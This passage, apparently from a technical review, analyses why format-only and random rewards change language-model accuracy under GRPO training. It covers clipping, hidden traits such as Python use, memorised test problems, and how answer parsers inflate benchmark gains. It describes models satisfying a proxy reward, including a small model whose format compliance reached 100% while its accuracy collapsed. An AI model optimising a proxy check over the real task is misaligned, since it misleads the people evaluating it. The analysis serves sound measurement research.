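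Even the small format-only gains may not come from format. Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with random rewards, and the results were within half a point of format-only training on all five tests. On MATH-500, both runs scored 77.4%. If the model already used the right format almost every time, it would have had little to learn from the format reward, and both gains could come from some other effect of the training.

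Format may still have mattered for some models on unfamiliar types of tests. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 22.5% before training, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Format-only training raised this to 34.0%, the largest format-only gain in the study.

### Why the results vary

A model that already uses the required format has less to gain from a format-only reward. The base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B put only 60% of its MATH-500 answers in a box and gained 29 points, while the instruction-tuned models gained about 2 on average. Shao and colleagues found that models already trained with reinforcement learning improved little with nearly any reward. But none of these comparisons isolates the effect of starting format compliance. A very low starting rate of compliance can also prevent learning.

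How the model chooses its words during the test affects the starting score too. In their main results, Xin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B always pick the most probable next token. In a separate experiment, they let it choose tokens with some randomness:

| MATH-500 with random sampling | Format compliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.3% | 61.7% |
| Format-only reward | 96.3% | 70.1% |
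| Ground-truth reward | 95.0% | 74.0% |
| Fine-tuning on its own well-formatted responses | 95.0% | 71.3% |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions | 88.7% | 51.3% |

The untrained model scored 11 points higher than in the main results, so rewarding only the format improved accuracy by 8.4 points instead of 21.8. This was 68% of the gain from ground-truth rewards, down from 92% in the main results. The format-only model followed the format slightly more often than the ground-truth model but scored 3.9 points lower, so its remaining mistakes were not about format.

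The fourth row shows another kind of format-only training. The model wrote responses, the program discarded any in the wrong format, and the model then learned to imitate the rest. This worked about as well as GRPO with a format-only reward, so the gain does not depend on a peculiarity of GRPO such as clipping, one of the proposed explanations for gains from random rewards.

The prompt can change the base model's score by as much as training does. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the first study, Shao and colleagues report that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, compared with 13.8 points from 300 steps of format-only training. Wang and colleagues put one solved problem in the prompt, which raised the 7B model from 51.0% to 75.4% and the 1.5B model from 36.0% to 59.0% without any training. Four standard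 examples from Qwen's evaluation program raised the scores only to 59.2% and 49.8%. A format-only gain measured from the default prompt therefore includes some improvement that a better prompt could have produced without training.

A stricter format check might also produce a larger gain, because it rules out more kinds of useless response. Xin and colleagues used the strictest check and found some of the largest gains, but none of the three studies compares two checks in otherwise identical format-only runs, so this remains a guess. Stricter checks are also not always better. Lu and colleagues tried limiting the text after the box, which led to an early collapse, although their reward also included correctness.

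Training length probably explains more of the difference between the two 7B studies. At step 150, Shao and colleagues' format-only model scored 71.4%, close to the 72.6% that Xin and colleagues reported after a shorter run. The scores differ widely only if we use the result from step 300. The runs differ even more in updates than in steps. Shao and colleagues updated the model eight times per step, or 2,400 times in total, while Xin and colleagues describe a set-up with one update per step, or about 100 in total.

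A short experiment also gives ground-truth training less time to outperform format-only training. Xin and colleagues' ground-truth run gained 23.8 points on MATH-500, whereas Wang and colleagues' gained 30.0 points with the same 7B model, using the best result from up to 1,000 steps. Xin and colleagues' format-only gain of 21.8 points would be about 73% of that larger gain, instead of 92% of their own. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in other ways, but it shows how much a format-only fraction can depend on when the ground-truth run is stopped.

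## Why rewarding only the format can raise or lower accuracy

Format-only training makes a model write more responses like the ones that passed the format check, and those responses may share other traits besides their format. The training also made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write Python code more often, and its accuracy rose. In a much smaller model, format compliance reached 100% while accuracy fell almost to zero.

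### How GRPO learns from a pass-or-fail check

Suppose six of a problem's eight rollouts pass the format check and earn 1, and the other two earn 0. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.25 ÷ 0.433, or +0.58, and each failing one has −0.75 ÷ 0.433, or −1.73. If *p* is the share of the group that passes, the general formulas are:

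`advantage of a pass = √((1 − p) ÷ p)`

`advantage of a fail = −√(p ÷ (1 − p))`

| Rollouts that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the rarer result always gets the larger one.

The last row shows why format-only training eventually stops learning much. If each rollout independently has a 99% chance of passing the format check, all eight pass in about 92% of groups (0.99 to the eighth power). These groups give no gradient, so learning nearly stops. The share of all-pass groups falls to 43% at 90% compliance and to under 2% at 60%. At 1% compliance, all eight rollouts fail in about 92% of groups, which also gives no gradient. With a ground-truth reward, on a problem the model solves 75% of the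 time, all eight rollouts get the same reward in only about 10% of groups.

Saturation is consistent with the early stall that Xin and colleagues observed, but may not fully explain it. Their format-only model ended with 96.3% format compliance on MATH-500. If the training problems were similar, about a quarter of groups still contained both responses that passed the format check and responses that failed it. The model could learn from those groups to avoid its remaining format errors, but not to tell a right boxed answer from a wrong one.

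### Every token gets the same advantage

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, note that a token's advantage under GRPO does not depend on its position in the response. A trait can therefore spread without earning any reward of its own. Suppose four of the eight rollouts contain Python and all four have a box, while only two of the four written in prose have one. Six rollouts pass, as before. The average advantage is +0.58 for the Python rollouts and −0.58 for the prose ones, although the format check never looks for Python. For any trait:

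`difference in average advantage = (pass rate with the trait − pass rate without it) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards`

Here that gives (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.433, or about 1.15. The formula doesn't include correctness, so training reinforces a harmful trait as easily as a useful one. Because the model uses the same weights for every problem, a trait learned on some problems can carry over to others where it made no difference to the format.

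### Python that the model cannot run

Shao and colleagues found a trait like this in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before training, 65.0% of its MATH-500 responses contained Python, although the model could not run code. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, predicted its output token by token as 10.816653826391969, and then gave the correct answer, 3√13.

Responses with Python were correct 60.9% of the time, and responses without it were correct 28.0% of the time. One of the study's tables gives 35.0% for responses without Python, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall accuracy of 49.4%.

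Under the format-only reward, Python use rose to around 90% of responses within about 15 steps, over the same period that the model learned to box its answers. By step 150, 466 of the 500 responses contained Python. The table sorts the test problems by how the model answered them before and after training.

| Before → after | Problems | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in right answers |
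|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose → Python | 152 | 23.7% | 78.3% | +83 |
| Python → Python | 314 | 60.8% | 67.5% | +21 |
| Prose → prose | 23 | 56.5% | 91.3% | +8 |
| Python → prose | 11 | 63.6% | 45.5% | −2 |
| All | 500 | 49.4% | 71.4% | +110 |

Problems on which the model switched from prose to Python account for 83 of the 110 additional right answers, or about 75%. In the ground-truth run, by contrast, Python use rose at first but then fell, and at step 150 more than half of the responses were in prose.

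The improvement in the table may not be due to Python. The grading program could not read an answer in about 21% of the model's original responses, or roughly 105 problems. If most of those responses were in prose, many of the 83 new right answers could come from responses that now finish or include a boxed answer, whether or not they use Python.

Shao and colleagues therefore directly changed how often the models used Python. When they made every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python", accuracy rose by 15.0 points in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 24.2 points in the 1.5B version, without any training. A reward for including the word "python" brought its use above 99% within 20 steps and raised these models' scores at least as much as the prompt did. The prompt lowered accuracy in models without a useful coding habit, by 21.6 points in Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and 19.4 points in the general-purpose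 Qwen2.5-7B.

### Rewarding the box but not the Python

The most direct test gave a response a reward of 1 only if it had a non-empty box and did not contain the word "python". With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving.

The new reward also required a box, so if the ordinary format-only gain came only from boxing answers, the model should still have improved. Its failure to improve is the best evidence that the gain depended on Python. However, the new reward discouraged Python use instead of holding it constant. If the model had switched entirely to prose and its prose had stayed as accurate as before, its score would have fallen from 49.4% to 28.0%. A gain from boxing could have offset part of that loss without raising the score above 49.4%.

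Python was also not necessary for every gain. A ground-truth reward and a reward for matching likely wrong answers both improved the model even when responses with Python earned nothing. The wrong-answer reward produced as large a gain on MATH-500 with this restriction as without it, but a smaller one on harder tests. Shao and colleagues suggest that it works partly like a format reward, because a response has to contain an answer that the program can extract, and partly because many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones. The format reward has only the first advantage, which may be why it failed without Python.

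OLMo2-7B-SFT, the instruction-tuned OLMo model, showed the opposite pattern. It used Python in 98.0% of its responses, but only 21.0% of those were correct. It gave only ten prose responses, of which 40.0% were correct. The ordinary format-only reward lowered this model's accuracy, whereas the reward for a box without Python raised it by 8.9 points. Both rewards used the same box check, so the difference must come from how the rest of the response changed.

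OLMo2-7B-SFT could learn from a reward that required avoiding Python, even though 98% of its responses used Python. If each rollout has a 2% chance of avoiding it, about 28% of groups of sixteen contain at least one that does. If only one rollout in such a group earns the reward, its advantage is +3.87, so a few successes can have a large effect. It is less clear why the ordinary format-only reward lowered this model's accuracy, since its Python use could hardly rise further.

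Python use does not explain the results for every Qwen model either. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate with Python than without it, and ground-truth training improved it mostly by shifting it from Python to prose. Format-only training also improved this model but did not reduce its Python use, so something else must explain that gain.

### Less repetition and fewer cut-off answers

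Format-only training can also discourage repetition, because a response that repeats itself until it reaches the token limit usually fails the format check. Shao and colleagues tested repetition separately with a reward that was 0 if any piece of text appeared more than ten times in a response and 1 otherwise, regardless of whether the response contained a box or a correct answer. This reward improved both Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and AMC, but it had little effect on the other models or made them worse. The Qwen2.5-Math models repeated themselves more than the Llama and OLMo models before training, so reducing repetition could help them more.

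They also noticed that responses with Python seldom had this problem. The box check may have come to favour Python because these responses finish more often and so reach the box more often. If so, some of the benefit they attribute to Python comes from finishing. None of their experiments completely separates the two effects.

Response lengths in the experiments by Xin and colleagues fit this account. They allowed 3,072 tokens per response, and the average length fell during the first 30 steps with every reward they tried. With format-only and ground-truth rewards, it mostly kept falling. When they combined a reward for correct answers with one that favoured longer responses, the average length rose after the initial fall. By step 54, 52.9% of those responses reached the token limit and accuracy had dropped sharply.

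Some versions of GRPO, including the formula in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, also favour short complete solutions by dividing each rollout's contribution by its length. If the six passing rollouts in the earlier example have 500 tokens each and the two failing ones have 3,000 each, each token in a passing rollout gets a push about twice as strong as each token in a failing one, even though the failing rollouts have the larger advantage in absolute value.

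Finishing more solutions is a different improvement from putting existing answers in a box, because even a lenient parser cannot extract an answer that the model never reached.

### A small model that lost its accuracy

The researcher who audited the three GSM8K parsers also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with a format-only reward. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer between answer tags. Training used 100 problems, eight rollouts per problem and a limit of 512 tokens. The accuracy figures come from the last-number parser, which doesn't need the tags.

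| Training step | Format compliance | Last-number accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.8% | 22.8% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 6.0% |
| 40 | 99.8% | 3.7% |
| 60 | 100% | 4.0% |
| 80 | 100% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 100% | 2.5% |

The researcher ran the experiment with only one random seed, so another run might not collapse. The test also had only 50 problems, but a fall of 20 points is more than three standard errors, so the choice of problems alone is unlikely to explain it.

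Accuracy lost about 17 of its 20 points in the first 20 steps, while the model was still learning the tags. Once compliance was close to 100%, rewards were uniform within almost every group and accuracy changed little. This timing does not fit well with the researcher's suggestion that nothing in the training protected accuracy any longer once every rollout earned the format reward.

The model's tagged answers were not especially bad before training. In another run from the same starting model, 41.7% of responses had the tags and 10.0% had the right answer inside them, so about 24% of the tagged answers were right. If training had only made such responses more common, about 24% of tagged answers would still have been right, so the tagged responses themselves must have changed.

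The model may have begun to answer too early. Every rewarded rollout contained an opening answer tag, so training raised the probability of that tag. If it rose even where the reasoning was incomplete, the model would have started to skip steps. The 512-token limit could have added to this, because a short response is less likely to be cut off before the closing tag. The model may also have copied the prompt's example, which had the number 42 between the tags. Copying it for every problem would earn the full reward. Large updates to a small model could also have damaged its arithmetic in general. Reading a few dozen of the trained model's responses would probably show which of these happened.

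The parser might also have contributed. If the trained model put the right answer in the tags and then wrote another number, the last-number parser would have scored the response as wrong. But to explain the whole fall in accuracy, the parser would have had to miss about nine in ten right answers. In the audit it missed 12 of 140, or 9%, and answers at the end of a response should be the easiest for it to read. However, the audit used responses from the untrained model, and the trained model's responses may have ended differently. Scoring those responses by the content of their tags would show how much the parser contributed.

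Two other runs show that this model could use the tags without losing accuracy.

| Reward | Format compliance | Last-number accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 43.8% → 100% | 22.8% → 2.5% |
| Reference answer anywhere in the response | 39.0% → 6.2% | 25.8% → 33.5% |
| Both, weighted 30% format and 70% answer | 39.0% → 83.8% | 25.8% → 32.5% |

When trained with both rewards, the model learned to use the tags and gained about as much accuracy as it did from the answer reward alone. A tagged response earned less if its answer was wrong, so the model could not get the full reward by skipping the reasoning.

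The choice of parser also affects whether a study can detect this kind of damage. A parser that requires the format gives every unformatted response a score of 0, so replacing one with a formatted response cannot lower the score. The score falls only if the formatted responses become less accurate. The last-number parser also gives credit to unformatted responses, so its score falls when the model replaces correct unformatted responses with incorrect formatted ones.

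### Does clipping explain the gains?

Shao and colleagues found that random rewards also improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and they attribute this to clipping, the rule that limits how much changing a token's probability can increase GRPO's objective. Clipping uses the ratio between the token's current probability and its probability when the model generated the rollout. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token stops contributing to the update once its ratio exceeds 1.2 in a rollout with a positive advantage, or falls below 0.8 in a rollout with a negative advantage.

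With random rewards, a token is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so without clipping the effects cancel on average. With clipping, once a token's probability exceeds 1.2 times its starting value, only negative advantages still count, and they pull it back down. This can't happen to a token that starts at 0.85, because its probability would have to exceed 1.02. A token that starts at 0.02 gets pulled back once it passes 0.024. Shao and colleagues argue that common tokens therefore gain at the expense of rare ones, so the model does more of what it already does most, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes writing Python.

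In tests by Shao and colleagues, random rewards with clipping increased both accuracy and Python use. When they removed the effect of clipping in three ways, they found no reliable gain. But the comparison has two weaknesses. When they switched clipping off in the code, the results varied widely between seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy. When they instead changed the batch sizes so that clipping never applied, the model received only an eighth as many updates, so the lack of gain may reflect less training. The first version of their paper left the exact mechanism to future work. The abstract of the February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation and Python as a case study of what clipping can amplify.

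Chen and colleagues repeated the random-reward experiment with nearly the same settings and reached the opposite conclusion. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Their runs without clipping are stronger evidence than this calculation, which compares the sizes of the two effects but ignores their direction. With random rewards, the ordinary signal averages out to zero, so a much smaller effect that always acts in the same direction could still add up.

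Chen and colleagues instead propose that random rewards do less damage when most of a model's rollouts are already correct. They report gains for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a strong reasoning model, and much weaker results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. But in their equations, correct answers receive an average advantage of zero under random rewards, so the theory can explain why strong models train more steadily but not why their accuracy rises.

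Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four training algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL, which are designed to follow the true gradient of the expected reward more closely. It changed considerably under PPO and GRPO, and GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another. They also tried GRPO on a simple choice between two equally good options, and it drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start. This supports the idea that GRPO amplifies a model's existing tendencies, but not that it reliably improves accuracy.

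These tests of clipping all used random rewards. A format reward depends on what the model wrote, so its effects do not cancel out and it can change the model without clipping. Xin and colleagues provide evidence of this. They updated the model only once per batch of rollouts, so the ratio stayed at 1 and clipping should never have applied, but format-only training still produced a large gain.

In practice, small numerical differences between the program that generates rollouts and the one that trains the model can move the ratio away from 1. Xin and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment without clipping. The model scored 76.8% on MATH-500, the same as with clipping, but its three-test average was 55.0%, compared with 56.8% with clipping. This run rewarded both format and length, so their fine-tuning on well-formatted responses is still the better evidence about format alone.

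### Memorised test problems

*Reasoning or Memorization?* offers a different explanation for the gains from uninformative rewards. Qwen2.5's training data may have included MATH-500 problems and their solutions, and almost any further training could make the model more likely to recall them. The experiments tested random rewards, inverted rewards, and a reward for matching the model's most common wrong answer, but not a format reward.

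*Spurious Rewards Paradox* looks for the same effect inside the model. It identifies two groups of layers, which it calls the Functional Anchor and the Structural Adapter, as the place where training switches the model from reasoning to recall. The analysis treats a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This definition is a serious weakness for studying format, because a problem also meets it if the model solved it both times but boxed the answer only after training.

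Recall could still contribute to a format-only gain. If the model has seen a polished solution that ends in a box, responses that resemble it will pass the format check more often, and training will reinforce them. Observations by Shao and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-Math-7B relies on familiar material. The model kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in common benchmark problems, but stopped using Python when they retold the problems with a different story. A stored answer would not work with new numbers, so the model seems to have learned a method for familiar-looking problems, not only their answers.

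Memorised answers also can't explain the format-only gains that Xin and colleagues found on tests unlikely to have leaked. Chen and colleagues argue that leaked problems are not enough to explain the gains from random rewards, since Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B may also have been trained on them but gained much less than the 7B model. Their Llama example is weaker evidence, because they report signs of leaked MATH-500 problems in both its base model and its teacher model.

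The table shows which rewards each study used to test its explanation.

| Explanation or objection | Source | Rewards tested |
|---|---|---|
| More use of Python | Shao and colleagues | Format-only, random, incorrect, majority-vote and ground-truth |
| Less repetition | Shao and colleagues | A reward for avoiding repetition |
| Clipping favours existing habits | Shao and colleagues | Random |
| Clipping does not cause the gains | Chen and colleagues | Random |
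| GRPO drifts up or down by chance | Oertell and colleagues | Random, with ground truth for comparison |
| Gains do not need clipping | Xin and colleagues | Format-only with one update per batch; format and length with clipping off |
| Recall of leaked problems | *Reasoning or Memorization?* | Random and two kinds of incorrect reward |
| A switch to recall inside the model | *Spurious Rewards Paradox* | Mainly random or incorrect |

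The Python explanation is the only one that researchers have tested by changing what else a format-only reward encouraged. The studies of clipping and leaked problems show effects that could occur in format-only training, but they don't establish that those effects did occur.

### Is a format-only gain a measure of answer extraction?

Format-only training may filter the kinds of response a model writes, rather than only moving answers to where the parser can find them. The model stops writing the kinds that fail the format check and writes more of the kinds that pass. Its score should then approach the accuracy of the responses that the parser could read before training.

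| Model | Accuracy before | Readable responses before | Accuracy among readable responses | Accuracy after format-only training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Xin and colleagues, random sampling | 61.7% | 87.3% | 70.7% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Shao and colleagues | 49.4% | 78.9% | 62.6% | 71.4% at step 150, 63.2% at step 300 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Wang and colleagues | 36.0% | 59.6% | 60.4% | 65.0%, or 61.4% without the entropy term |

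In every row, the filter's prediction is within about a point of one result. The calculation is rough because it assumes that unreadable responses score zero, and because readable responses probably come more often from easy problems, which would make the prediction too high. The 71.4% at step 150 is well above the prediction, so filtering does not fully explain the results.

Answer extraction keeps the same reasoning and reads the answer already in the response, whereas a filter replaces one response with another, so even a perfect filter would not measure extraction. The failed response may have had the right answer in prose, a wrong answer in prose, or no answer because it ran out of tokens. Replacing it with a boxed right answer raises the strict score by the same amount in all three cases, but only the first is a change of format alone.

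Changing the prompt can also raise accuracy while making fewer responses readable. When Shao and colleagues replaced Qwen's default prompt with one that only labelled the question as a math problem, the share of readable responses fell from 78.9% to 72.1%, but accuracy rose from 49.4% to 55.8%. An irrelevant Latin prompt produced 84.1% readable responses, compared with 93.1% for a detailed prompt with formatting instructions, but accuracy was 7.2 points higher with the Latin prompt. The prompts must also have changed how the model solved problems.

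Format-only training can also affect scores on tests that don't involve boxed numbers. Xin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on mathematics, then tested it on two programming benchmarks that run the model's code to check that it works. Format-only training raised its score from 52.4% to 62.2% on HumanEvalPlus and from 40.5% to 50.5% on MBPPPlus. Ground-truth training left the first score almost unchanged, at 51.8%, and raised the second to 52.6%. Each result comes from a single run, and the grading program has to find the code in the response, so some of the gain could come from tidier output. More practice at writing Python might also have contributed, since putting a number in a box does not make a program work.

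## Re-scoring saved outputs with a second parser

Format-only training can change every part of a response, so the gain it produces doesn't show how much of a model's benchmark gain came only from moving answers into a box. Re-scoring measures this directly because it leaves the responses unchanged. Researchers score both models' saved responses to the same questions twice, first with the parser used to measure the original gain and then with one that accepts an answer in the box or in the text. The format gain is the part of the original gain that disappears with the second parser. The method needs no training run. Lyu spent about 30 hours of GPU time generating responses for the main study, then scored them on a laptop.

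### Lyu's models, tests and parsers

Lyu applied the method to pairs of models, each made up of a public base model and a version that other researchers had trained and released. A pair qualified only if its developers had applied RLVR directly to the base model, with no supervised fine-tuning or distillation (training on another model's responses) in between. Seven pairs entered the main study, but three showed no clear gain outside mathematics that could be re-scored with the new parser. The main result comes from the other four. Two start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one from Qwen2.5-7B and one from Mistral-7B, and all four trained models come from one research group's SimpleRL releases.

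Lyu tested the models mainly on 500 questions from each of three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, which covers many academic subjects; MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; and ARC-Challenge, a science test. The models had been trained with RLVR on mathematics, so a gain on these benchmarks would suggest that what they learned transfers to other subjects.

Each model answered every question under two prompts. One asked for a single letter inside a box, and the other did not specify a format. The prompts differ less than they seem to for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because its default system message, an instruction placed before every question, already asks for a box.

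Lyu copied four multiple-choice parsers from public code and wrote a fifth. The new parser accepts a letter in a box, after a phrase such as "the answer is", alone on a line, or after "option" or "choice". If it finds none of these, it marks the response wrong. The table shows the gain on ARC-Challenge from Qwen2.5-7B to its trained successor, as measured with each parser. All the parsers scored the same responses, which were generated with the prompt that requests a box.

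| Parser | Where it looks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | The last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's parser | A box, then other explicit statements of the answer | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | A box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line that says "Answer:" and a letter | −1.8 |

The format gain is 20.8 points and the format share is 68% when the MATH parser is the original and Lyu's is the second. The simple-evals parser shows a small loss because it looks for a line that neither prompt requested. It scored the trained model at exactly 0% in 14 of its 25 readable comparisons outside mathematics.

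The true gain in this example is probably below 9.8 points. Lyu's parser found no answer in 56 of the base model's 500 responses, compared with 7 of the trained model's. The Qwen2.5-Math parser found the right answer in 43 of those 56, often because the base model had written out the whole option on its own line. Counting those 43 answers as correct would raise the base model's score by 8.6 points. Language models grading a sample of 80 questions from this test rated both the base and trained models 90% accurate.

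However, the second parser has to work equally well on both models, and a more lenient parser does not always do so. In an earlier pilot, Lyu used one that accepted looser patterns, such as any word after an equals sign. On one set of MMLU responses, it extracted an answer from 80% of the base model's and almost 100% of the trained model's, and the measured gain was 14.2 points. Lyu's final parser extracted answers at similar rates from both models, 93% and 96%, and the measured gain was only 3.8 points.

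### How much of the gain was format?

Each comparison covers one model pair, one benchmark, one prompt and one public parser. Lyu pooled the 46 comparisons in which the public parser showed a clear gain and the new parser could read enough answers from both models. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public parsers but only 4.0 with the new parser, making the pooled format share 82%. The 95% interval of 77% to 87% reflects the choice of questions but not the choice of models. The share was between 81% and 84% on each of the three benchmarks.

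The gain shrank because training had made the models box their answers more often. Among responses with an answer that Lyu's parser could read, 27% from the base models contained a box, compared with 58% from the trained models. Most of the base models' unboxed answers followed a phrase such as "the answer is". Responses that ran out of tokens do not explain the difference, which was larger (35% versus 82%) on questions where neither model reached the token limit.

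The results were different for mathematics, where 96% to 97% of the readable responses on MATH-500 and GSM8K contained a box both before and after training. The gains were therefore almost the same with the two box-only parsers as with Lyu's parser, and the format share was about 1%.

This can be compatible with the large format-only gains on MATH-500. In the mathematics comparisons that Lyu pooled, the new parser could extract an answer from 95% of the base models' responses, so better extraction could add little. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the grading program could parse only 79% of the base model's MATH-500 responses. Format-only gains can also include newly finished solutions, which re-scoring counts as real improvement.

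### Checks on the 82% figure

Lyu wrote the second parser, so its rules could have produced the result. As a check, two language models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each read 2,720 of the responses. They were given the question, the options and the response, but not the correct answer or the name of the model that wrote the response. They agreed on 98% of the responses, and Claude Opus 5.5 decided the rest.

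The Claude readers chose the same letter as Lyu's parser in 98.6% of the responses where the parser found one. They also found answers that the parser had missed in about a tenth of the responses. Those answers were right more often for the trained models, so the readers measured a somewhat larger real gain and a format share of 77%. The sample was too small to establish whether 77% and 82% differ. No person has checked the readings, so an error shared by all three Claude models would go unnoticed.

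Most other choices changed the share by only a few points. The share was 79% with the prompt that requests a box and 86% with the other prompt. Including every readable comparison with a non-zero reported gain, positive or negative, lowered it to 75%.

The choice of public parser had a larger effect. The format share was 85% and 83% for the two parsers that search only the box, but 56% for the Qwen2.5-Math parser, which also searches the text. On questions outside mathematics, the Qwen2.5-Math parser extracted about 90% of the Qwen2.5-Math-7B base model's answers, whereas the MATH parser extracted about 30%. Researchers can measure this extraction rate before training, and if it is low, training may produce a large format gain.

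Lyu also used the Qwen2.5-Math parser as the second parser. On the 18 comparisons that both second parsers could handle, the pooled format share was 83% with the Qwen2.5-Math parser and 86% with Lyu's own. The gap was larger within benchmarks. On MMLU, the Qwen2.5-Math parser gave a share of 105% and Lyu's gave 86%, while on the other two benchmarks the Qwen2.5-Math parser gave 72% and Lyu's gave 85%. In 5 of the 18 comparisons, one parser showed a gain from training and the other did not. The evidence for a large format share across these models is therefore stronger than the evidence for any single comparison.

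### Where the result does not hold

The one larger pair with enough measurable gains had a format share of 2% (interval −19% to 20%), so the 82% figure does not extend to it. The pair is Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with DAPO, a different training method from another group. Before generating these responses, Lyu had declared that a share below 40% would limit the main result to models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

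The 32B base model had less formatting to learn. It used a box in 99% of its responses when the prompt requested one, compared with 42% for the smaller base models. Without the request, even the trained 32B model boxed only 15% of its answers. But the size, training method and base model all changed together, so we cannot tell from a single pair which of them mattered.

A low format share, such as the 2% here, does not prove that the original parser worked well, because the two parsers found similar gains from different answers by coincidence. Seven of the nine comparisons used the prompt with no format request, under which the MATH parser could read at most 3% of the base model's responses and 12% to 19% of the trained model's. Its gains of 10 to 12 points came from those few boxed answers. Lyu's parser read most of the responses and found gains of 10 to 13 points.

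Changing the prompt can have as large an effect as changing the model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its SimpleRL-Zoo successor on MMLU, the format share was 88% when the prompt included a request for a boxed answer and 86% when it did not. In the pilot, Lyu replaced the default system message with a different request for a boxed letter, and the share fell to 31%.

With the pilot prompt, Lyu's parser found no answer in 45% of the base model's responses and 24% of the trained model's. Where it found an answer, the two models were about equally accurate, at 56% and 57%, so most of the remaining gain came from giving an answer at all. This counts as a real gain in the format share, but if stating an answer is considered part of the format, nearly the whole gain was format.

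Training can also move answers outside the parts of the output that the second parser searches, as happened in a small pilot with Llama-3.1-8B on 50 questions from each of two benchmarks. After training, measured accuracy fell by 19 points with Lyu's parser, did not change with the MATH parser, and rose by 5 points with the Open-Reasoner-Zero parser. When Lyu's parser extracted an answer, the trained model was slightly more accurate than the base model, so the 19-point loss mostly reflects outputs from which it extracted no answer. The main study's rules would have excluded these comparisons because the extraction rates differed too much.

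The headline figure of 82% comes almost entirely from the three Qwen pairs, which account for 98.5% of the total reported gain. Parsers that look for a boxed answer first account for 97.6% of that gain, but the repositories these parsers come from do not use them on most of these benchmarks. The 82% therefore describes what would happen if someone tested these models this way, and does not estimate how much of any published gain comes from format.

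Published gains could still have the same problem. Lyu surveyed 18 recent releases and found 17 sets of multiple-choice results outside mathematics, at least 13 of which came from answers extracted from generated text. But Lyu could not reproduce the published figures closely enough to divide them. SimpleRL-Zoo reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 18.6 points on MMLU. On Lyu's responses to the prompt that requests a box, the change was a gain of 31.8 points with the MATH parser, a gain of 3.8 with Lyu's parser, and a loss of 12.2 with the Qwen2.5-Math parser. Dividing the published gain would require the responses behind it, or new ones generated with the same prompt and settings.

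### Low scores for the base model

When the saved outputs are not available, a rougher check is to compare the reported base model score with other measurements of the same model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu did this in a 2025 essay on seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers, using official figures from Qwen and standardised tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers reported much lower base scores than these sources did, and in several cases the trained model's reported score was below the base model's score in these sources.

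Chandak and colleagues suggest several causes: prompts that did not ask for the right format, parsers that missed answers, unsuitable sampling settings, and different limits on response length. A researcher can fix all of these without training the model. They argue that if training mainly helps the model cope with a poor test set-up, the gain is not an improvement in reasoning.

The study by Shao and colleagues, one of the seven, gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B a base score of 49.4% on MATH-500, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. The table recalculates the gains in the early abstract that the essay quotes, changing only the base score.

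| Reward | Score after training | Gain from 49.4% | Gain from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format-only | 65.8% | 16.4 | 1.5 |
| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Incorrect answers | 74.0% | 24.6 | 9.7 |
| Ground truth | 78.2% | 28.8 | 13.9 |

The higher base score almost eliminates the format-only gain and lowers the format-only fraction from 57% to 11%. Graphcore's research blog makes the same adjustment in round numbers in its summary of the paper by Shao and colleagues, and puts the format-only gain at about zero.

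This calculation is weak because the two scores come from different test set-ups. The set-up that gave the base model 64.3% might also have raised the trained models' scores. If it added 15 points to every model, all the original gains would be correct. The adjusted gains are right only if the better set-up helps the base model but not the trained ones. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained models and individual responses, which would allow a direct test.

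Hochlehnert and colleagues provide part of that test. They ran several released models through the same set-up as the base model, but those models had learned from rewards for correct answers rather than a format-only reward.

| Model | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3% | 17.3% | 8.7% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9% | 30.1% | 10.7% |
| LIMR | 76.5% | 34.9% | 7.8% |
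| Oat-Zero | 79.4% | 34.4% | 8.8% |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 82.9% | 35.0% | 10.7% |

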